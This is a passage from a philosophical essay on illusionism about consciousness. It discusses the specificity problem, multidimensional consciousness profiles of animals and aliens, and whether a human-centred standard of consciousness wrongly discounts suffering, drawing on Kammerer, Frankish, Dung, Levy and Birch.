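Illusionists have to restate the charge of liberalism slightly, as they did the charge of chauvinism. If consciousness has no hidden nature, a generous definition can't attribute it to something that *really* lacks it, but the definition can become too broad to be useful. A word that applies to people, bacteria and cruise control doesn't help us say what happens to a patient under anaesthetic.

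Scientists who apply a theory of human consciousness to other systems face the same difficulty, known as the specificity problem. Shevlin (2021), in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem*, says it arises because no animal or machine is likely to have exactly the human architecture. SelfAwarePatterns' *The specificity problem* (2022) illustrates this with global workspace theory, according to which a state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems. The question is whether any system that shares information widely would be conscious, however simple, or whether it would also need memories of particular events, an ability to plan, and some awareness of itself.

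The most generous answer has practical consequences. In 2017 the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues argued that a few straightforward changes would make a self-driving car conscious. Schwitzgebel explains that the car would need several input and several output systems, a memory and a central hub connecting them. He adds that anyone who doubts that such a car would be conscious cannot straightforwardly accept the simplest version of the theory.

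Shevlin's solution is a "modest theoretical approach", in which researchers would use theories alongside evidence that depends less on theory, such as behaviour that goes with consciousness in humans, and use each to correct the other. If a car met a theory's conditions but showed none of this behaviour, they might make the theory more specific. This procedure suits a realist, who can hope that the corrections lead towards the truth. An illusionist can use it only to arrive at a more useful concept, and has to explain what the concept is useful for, which leads back to Dung's approach.

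### Four cases

The table applies the proposals to the neuralist, who introspects in terms of dopamine levels and firing rates, and to three systems that exist.

| | Useful self-representation | Profile | Revision by purpose | Building up, with Frankish's stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralist | Yes, perhaps more than humans | Strong self-monitoring; the rest depends on its other abilities | Yes, if its states are good or bad for it | Yes, if it cares which states it is in |
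| Octopus | Unknown | Perhaps little unity; researchers can study the rest | Probably | Probably |
| Computer monitoring its memory use | Yes, unless memory use is the wrong kind of state | Almost empty | Probably not | Yes, if freeing memory counts as a preference |
| Bacterium | Only if its chemical record counts | Near the edge | Probably not | Only if keeping its internal conditions stable counts as a preference |

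The neuralist does well on all four proposals, so each corrects the mistake the objectors complained about. A neuralist could still do badly on some of them, for instance if it could describe its dopamine levels perfectly but did not care about anything. It would then do badly because of what it lacked, not because of how it described itself.

The proposals rank an octopus and a laptop differently. If the standard is useful self-representation, we currently have better evidence that the laptop meets it, because engineers designed the laptop to monitor itself and nobody has yet shown that an octopus represents its own mental states. This result may be unwelcome to objectors who began by defending rich self-models. On the other proposals, the octopus has a much stronger claim. The octopuses that Crook injected with acid seemed to want relief, and it is hard to find anything that a laptop wants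 in the same sense.

None of the proposals by itself determines whether a bacterium counts as conscious. That also depends on how much complexity one requires or how strictly one uses a word such as "preference".

### Where human choices return

The profiles do best overall. They are informative and do not place any species at the top of the scale, though they have no clear outer limit. But somebody has to select the dimensions. Birch and colleagues acknowledge that no number of dimensions would capture every interesting difference, so "we have to be pragmatic". *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a later framework by Dung and Albert Newen that makes a different selection. It has ten dimensions, some of which concern how an animal processes information and not only what it experiences.

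It is harder to agree on how to weight the dimensions than on which ones to include. Suppose a crow scores 4 for touch and 8 for planning, and an octopus scores 9 for touch and 5 for planning. If both dimensions count equally, the octopus leads by 14 to 12. If planning counts double, the crow leads by 20 to 19, although neither animal has changed. Birch and colleagues avoid this problem by refusing to add up the scores, but anyone who has to compare the two animals for a practical purpose will end up adding them, even if only roughly and implicitly.

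*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* argues, plausibly, that everyday judgements give some signs of consciousness too much weight and others too little. It proposes using frameworks such as Birch's to make this visible. A profile from such a framework can show that somebody has ignored smell, but not how much smell ought to count.

Human choices would matter less if consciousness turned out to be a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how we classify things. The philosophers Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne have compared the signs of consciousness to the symptoms of a disease. If the signs regularly occur together, one underlying property may explain why. Scientists who identified that property could test for it even in a creature that showed few of the usual signs, without having to weigh the dimensions against each other. Frankish is not convinced that there is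 such a kind. Even if scientists found one in mammals, they would still have to decide whether an alien that showed all the signs but had a different mechanism was conscious.

These proposals are less human-centred than the resemblance standard, even though people choose what a profile includes. People also choose what to include in a description of a mountain, but the mountain's height does not depend on them. Suppose humans had evolved a magnetic sense and it had become part of our introspective illusion. By the resemblance standard, an octopus without that sense would have been less conscious than it is now, though nothing about the octopus would have changed. In a profile of the octopus, the scores for touch and planning would have stayed the same. We might have added a dimension for the magnetic sense and found that pigeons and sharks also have one.

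The aliens could also draw up profiles, with dimensions we had never considered, and they might leave out some of ours. The two sets of profiles would not contradict each other, and each species could add the other's dimensions to its own profiles. The two species could then agree on all the scores and still disagree about which dimensions matter most.

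## Whether a human-centred standard is a moral mistake

"Room temperature" is a human-centred term, since it means roughly 20°C because people are comfortable at that temperature. The definition does no harm until somebody uses it to decide how to treat animals with different needs. For example, a zookeeper who kept every enclosure at room temperature would make the emperor penguins suffer.

The same is true of the resemblance standard. If "barely conscious" only means "unlike humans in a certain respect", the aliens who read their minds like gauges can ignore their low score. They can't ignore it if humans also accept a moral rule that links consciousness to how much suffering counts:

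1. The more conscious a being is, the more its suffering counts.
2. A being is conscious to the degree that its introspective illusion resembles the human one.
3. So the more a being's introspective illusion resembles the human one, the more its suffering counts.

A doctor with one dose of painkiller might then have to give it to a human with a sprained wrist rather than to an alien with a crushed limb.

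Many people accept something like the opening premise, but usually because they think of consciousness as felt quality. Illusionists deny that felt quality exists. If they use "conscious" to mean having an illusion like the human one, they can't assume that the premise still holds, because they have rejected the usual reason for accepting it. They need to explain why suffering matters if illusionism is true.

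### Piotr's nights

Kammerer, in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, put this problem to his fellow illusionists in 2019. As Dung sets out the options, everything depends on how far value rests on phenomenal consciousness:

| Value rests on phenomenal consciousness | What follows if illusionism is true | Torture |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly | Nihilism: nothing is good or bad | Not bad |
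| Partly | A moderate revision of ethics | Less bad than people think |
| Not at all | No change | As bad as people think |

Illusionists would presumably like to say that phenomenal states don't matter morally at all, but Kammerer has an example that makes this difficult. In it, a man called Piotr really does have phenomenal states. Every night he wakes up and spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it has no lasting effect on him. Kammerer has removed the bad memories and most other things that could make Piotr's nights terrible, but they still seem terrible, apparently because of how they feel.

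Kammerer then imagines Piotr's zombie twin, who has all the same desires and judgements during that hour but no phenomenal states. He accepts that the twin's condition is bad too, but doubts that it is exactly as bad as Piotr's. If it were, the phenomenal and functional sides of Piotr's pain would each be enough to make it exactly that bad, which Kammerer thinks would be an "amazing coincidence". If illusionism is true, everyone who has ever been in pain has been in the twin's position.

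Frankish replies that when he tries to imagine Piotr, he remembers the worst pain he has ever had, imagines it being even worse, and tells himself that it is irreducibly subjective. But if illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was a functional state, so he is imagining Piotr in the zombie twin's condition and adding a theoretical label, which doesn't hurt. The twin seems better off only because people imagine him by thinking of a few desires and judgements instead of remembering a real pain, and this is a very poor sketch of what happens in somebody in agony.

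Frankish also reverses the example. To imagine purely phenomenal pain, we would have to take away all of Piotr's reactions. He would not be tense or frightened, would have no trouble thinking about pleasant things, would not want relief, and would not even believe he was in pain. Frankish doubts he can imagine this, and he certainly doesn't find it worse than having all the reactions without the phenomenal quality.

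Kammerer's challenge is for people who already accept illusionism, and Frankish's reply seems a good answer for them. Realists will say that the pain Frankish remembers was phenomenal, and his reply gives them no reason to think otherwise.

The twins can't show whether the human illusion matters, because both have it. Suppose a third brother, Pavel, introspects as the aliens do. During his hour, he can think of nothing but the pain, he is terrified, and he is desperate for it to stop. He knows all this about himself, but it never strikes him that his pain has a private, indescribable feel. The argument about the painkiller implies that Pavel's nights hardly count. Yet if illusionism is true, he lacks only a false impression of his pain, and it is hard to see how lacking it would comfort him. Muehlhauser's hunch that the illusion makes the moral difference came from an ankle injury he hadn't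 noticed, whereas Pavel does notice his pain.

### Dung's three arguments

Dung thinks that if illusionism is true, quasi-phenomenal states have all the value that people attributed to phenomenal ones, so torture is as bad as we thought. His three arguments for this all start from familiar experiences. To see how far they extend, we can return to the sea creature that exchanges memories with strangers by meshing. Suppose a stranger sometimes breaks off halfway, and the creature then drifts for days without feeding and later goes a long way to avoid that stranger. This state, which we can call "rupture", has little in common with pain, but it seems bad for the creature.

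Dung argues, among other things, that when people judge that "this" is bad, they are pointing at their pain, whatever it turns out to be. The judgment also covers the pain of Pavel and the aliens if it is the same kind of state as ours. It doesn't cover rupture, because no human has ever been in that state and so no one could have pointed at it. But judging that a pain is bad doesn't imply that nothing else is bad.

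Dung also argues from examples. People who think phenomenal states have value usually cite cases such as a man who is regularly in excruciating pain. If illusionism is true, the man is in a functional state, so the example supports the value of functional states equally well. But the man has the illusion as well as the pain, and a defender of the resemblance standard could say his pain matters because of the illusion. Examples of newborns and injured dogs count against this, since their pain seems bad whether or not they have any illusion about it. Rupture is harder to judge. Many people would probably feel some concern for the creature, though their intuitions about it are bound to be weaker than those about a dog.

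Finally, Dung argues that the alternatives are worse. Nihilism is very hard to believe, and a moderate revision makes it hard to explain why torture and factory farming are extremely bad. If neither phenomenal nor quasi-phenomenal states have value in themselves, then either pain isn't bad or it is bad only because of what it causes. This argument shows that some functional states matter if anything does, but not which ones, so it gives us no reason to include or exclude rupture.

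Dung objects that the moderate view seems unable to explain why pain that people can introspect and report matters so much more than entirely unconscious pain. This might give a defender of the resemblance standard some support, because if introspection makes such a difference in humans, perhaps an animal without it suffers less. But unconscious pain in humans also does not seize attention or make anyone desperate for relief, and that could explain the difference without introspection.

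Dung concludes that quasi-phenomenal states have the value people attributed to phenomenal ones, but he doesn't claim that only quasi-phenomenal states have value. Rupture could therefore be bad in itself even if it isn't a quasi-phenomenal state, and Dung would allow us to redefine "conscious" to include it.

### What makes pain bad

To decide whether rupture matters, we need to know what makes pain bad. Frankish thinks its badness lies in the reactions that make up pain in the functional sense, such as fear, restlessness and the desire for relief. These reactions are part of the pain, so his view does not imply that pain is bad only because of what it leads to.

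People in pain say that it feels bad rather than listing their reactions. A realist may take this to express direct knowledge of a bad quality, but Frankish thinks it shows that they don't know what pain really is. In creatures that can reflect, pain reliably produces the belief that they are in a bad state, and this reliability justifies the belief. But a creature can be in a bad state without believing that it is.

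On this account, Pavel's nights are as bad as his brothers'. An injured dog's pain can be very bad too. Rupture is a harder case, because the creature may have nothing quite like fear or restlessness. But rupture disrupts its life for days, and it works hard to avoid another one. If effects like these make pain bad, it would be arbitrary to ignore them in a creature just because it reacts in unfamiliar ways.

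Frankish also argues that if intrinsic value depends on phenomenal consciousness, realists have to draw a sharp line between creatures that matter for their own sake and creatures that don't. An illusionist can ask how we should care about a creature instead of whether we should. How we should care depends on what the creature is sensitive to and how it reacts. The zookeeper asks this kind of question when she finds out which temperatures suit the penguins and which suit the lizards.

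This works well as long as the zookeeper can look after all the animals. If she has to choose between them, she also needs to know how much each animal's suffering counts. Frankish admits that no theory of consciousness can tell her that. Someone could therefore study the aliens' needs carefully and still decide that human needs always come first.

### If consciousness is not special

In the later and more radical *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that if the mind is entirely physical, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral importance, even if it exists. He says people treat sentience, the capacity for phenomenal states, as a "magic bullet" that settles which creatures matter, while disagreeing about what it is and which creatures have it. He compares this to how people agreed that they had to obey the will of God but disagreed about what God wanted.

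Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism still under threat*, restates his two main arguments:

- **Indeterminacy:** Phenomenal consciousness can make a special moral difference only if, in most cases, there is a fact about whether a being has it. If the mind is physical, there will often be no such fact about beings whose brains or programs differ from ours.
- **Justification:** People are extremely confident that phenomenal pain is specially bad because introspection seems to show it directly. But introspection misrepresents phenomenal states in other ways, so it doesn't justify such confidence.

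Kammerer says that both arguments also work against quasi-phenomenal states, so they threaten Dung's position too. According to Kammerer, Dung has replied that introspection can be wrong about some things and right about others. We can reliably tell by introspection whether we are in pain or smelling hot chocolate, for example, and introspection may be just as reliable about value. Kammerer answers that we can tell two states apart without attributing anything extraordinary to either. Judging that pain has a *special* kind of value does attribute something extraordinary to it, as do the judgements that it is non-physical or immediately known, which he thinks are mistaken. He also compares people's confidence in introspection to belief in the Bible. Finding one error should hardly trouble a reader who expected only some historical truth, but it should destroy the confidence of a reader who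 thought every word infallible.

Pain can still matter on this view, which Kammerer compares to the rejection of sexism. Men have rights, but being male doesn't give them any that women lack. Similarly, phenomenal pain may matter without mattering more than very similar states that aren't phenomenal.

If Kammerer is right, we should reject the opening premise of the argument about the painkiller. The aliens may be barely conscious by the resemblance standard, but that is no reason to treat their wounds last. The standard is still odd, but it does much less harm. Kammerer also warns against replacing sentience with another property that divides creatures into those that matter and those that don't. Likeness to the human illusion would be an especially poor replacement, since he thinks introspective illusions misled people about value to begin with.

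A difficulty for Kammerer's view is that people rely on the moral difference between conscious and unconscious states. He points out that we worry a great deal about pain during surgery, but not about whatever similar states might remain in an anaesthetised patient's brain. If consciousness isn't morally special, we need another reason for not worrying. Perhaps the patient's states don't involve any fear or desire for relief, and so aren't very similar to pain. But that has to be shown, and it may be as hard to say whether a bee desires something as to say whether it is conscious.

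### Levy's mice and the robot child

One can reach a similar conclusion without assuming illusionism. In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) argues that moral status may depend largely on functional properties, such as having a point of view and the ability to use information for many purposes. He adds, half jokingly, that he has a personal interest in the matter, since he would rather not count for less than a kitten and his own experiences, apart from pain, seem rather faint to him.

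Some philosophers hold that phenomenal consciousness gives a being a special dignity, which makes it wrong to sacrifice that being for the greater good. Levy objects that mice are almost certainly phenomenally conscious. If they have the same dignity as people, it would be wrong to set traps around a grain store, even if many people depended on the grain. Making dignity a matter of degree may not help, because for all we know mantis shrimps have richer visual experience than we do. Their eyes have at least 12 kinds of light-sensitive cell, while ours have three kinds for colour.

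Levy also argues that philosophers credit phenomenal consciousness with advantages that come from access to information. In one example, a prisoner wants his children to flourish but can't find out whether they do. He would be much better off if he were aware that they were flourishing, but he lacks information about them rather than a feeling.

In another example, someone on a planet of intelligent robots dissects a robot child while its mother begs them to stop. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel thinks that if the robots have no phenomenal consciousness, only someone "seriously confused" would call this wrong. Levy suspects that it would wrong the child and its mother almost as much as if they were biological. He adds that if functional properties are enough for moral status, we are probably much closer to building AI systems that matter morally than if phenomenal consciousness is required.

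On Levy's view, the aliens count for a lot morally, whatever the resemblance standard implies about them, because they have plans, know their own minds and can use what they know. They could even count for more than humans. But Levy's argument also has a human-centred element. He starts from the conviction that humans normally count for more than mice, and rejects theories that can't explain it. Philosophers of another species would start from a different conviction. Levy himself mentions that an animal may suffer more than a person from the same pain, because it can't understand that the pain will soon be over.

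Broader moral concern can also require people to make sacrifices. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) observe in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists are increasingly open to the idea that insects are sentient and that AI could soon be. If a bee's suffering counted only one ten-thousandth as much as a person's, a hive of 50,000 bees would still count as much as five people. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to reconsider the weights, but not to return to a narrow standard of consciousness, because the absurdity is not evidence about whether bees are conscious.

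### Birch's bird

If consciousness has special moral importance, a narrow standard of consciousness can do a lot of damage. Birch (2022) argues that when a being consciously experiences the success or frustration of its interests, those interests deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. He leaves open how much higher that priority should be.

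As we saw, Birch thinks that one popular form of materialism leaves it indeterminate whether birds, fish and octopuses are conscious. If so, it is also indeterminate whether their interests deserve the higher priority. People still have to decide what to do, and he considers four rules for such animals:

- Treat them as conscious or as non-conscious, whichever you like, as long as you are consistent.
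- Whenever they might suffer, treat them exactly as if they were conscious.
- Treat them as conscious in those situations, but always put definitely conscious animals first.
- Treat them as conscious in those situations, but give extra weight to definitely conscious animals.

Birch then imagines a species of bird that evolves to think about ethics. The birds form their own concept of consciousness by reflecting on their own states, and it is indeterminate whether the concept applies to mammals. If they adopt the rule that lets them choose how to treat indeterminate cases, they would be allowed to treat humans as non-conscious. If they put definite cases first or give them extra weight, they would be allowed to discount human suffering because human brains are built differently from theirs. Birch calls this kind of preference "taxonomic chauvinism". Only the rule of treating indeterminate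 cases exactly as if they were conscious avoids it. But if we could save only one of two beings from torture, that rule would give no preference to a definitely conscious being over an indeterminate one, which Birch also finds hard to accept.

Humans had no reason to mind when the aliens in the earlier example called them "barely zorn", but Birch's birds show that such a word matters when it affects who gets help. Anyone who discounts the aliens for lacking the human illusion has to accept that the aliens may discount humans for lacking gauges. This doesn't prove that the resemblance standard is morally wrong, because its defender could accept that each species may favour its own kind of mind. But few people would think it reasonable for an alien doctor to leave a screaming human untreated because he couldn't rate his pain to the nearest percent.

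### Caring more about minds like ours

A defender of the resemblance standard could say, without further justification, that they simply care more about minds like their own. Tomasik concedes that "we can care about whatever we want", and says he is drawn to such a view himself. For years, he thought pain mattered only if the sufferer reflected on it. He changed his mind in 2013, largely because of Carl Shulman's comments.

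Tomasik's invisible ghosts, who suffer when we wear green hats, suggest that what matters to us extends beyond our own introspection. A defender of the human-centred standard can accept this and still ignore alien minds, because the ghosts have minds just like ours. But Tomasik wants to prevent suffering similar to his own, and he concludes that he should also care about minds that are too alien for him to imagine but resemble his in ways an outside observer could discover. Counting only suffering he can imagine having would exclude emotions that nobody reflects on, just because of how imagination works.

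Tomasik still relies on likeness to himself, but the likeness can be in how a mind works rather than in how it describes itself. The aliens' distress disrupts their plans as ours does, so it qualifies. Rupture may qualify too, though less clearly.

The defender can refuse this further step without contradicting any fact. But people can be wrong about what they value, and examples can help them find out. Would the defender really care less about Pavel than about his brothers, or less about the woman who gradually learns to introspect in terms of brain chemistry? If not, likeness to the human illusion isn't what they care about. If they would, argument may not change their mind. Even so, they shouldn't say that they care less about the aliens *because* the aliens are barely conscious. By their own definition, "barely conscious" only means that the aliens' illusion is unlike ours, so this repeats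 the preference without giving a reason for it.

People can also favour their own kind without the resemblance standard. A mother at the scene of a bus crash may run to her own child first, and few would blame her. She doesn't need to believe that the other children are in less pain, and if she did, she might leave them without help after her own child was safe.
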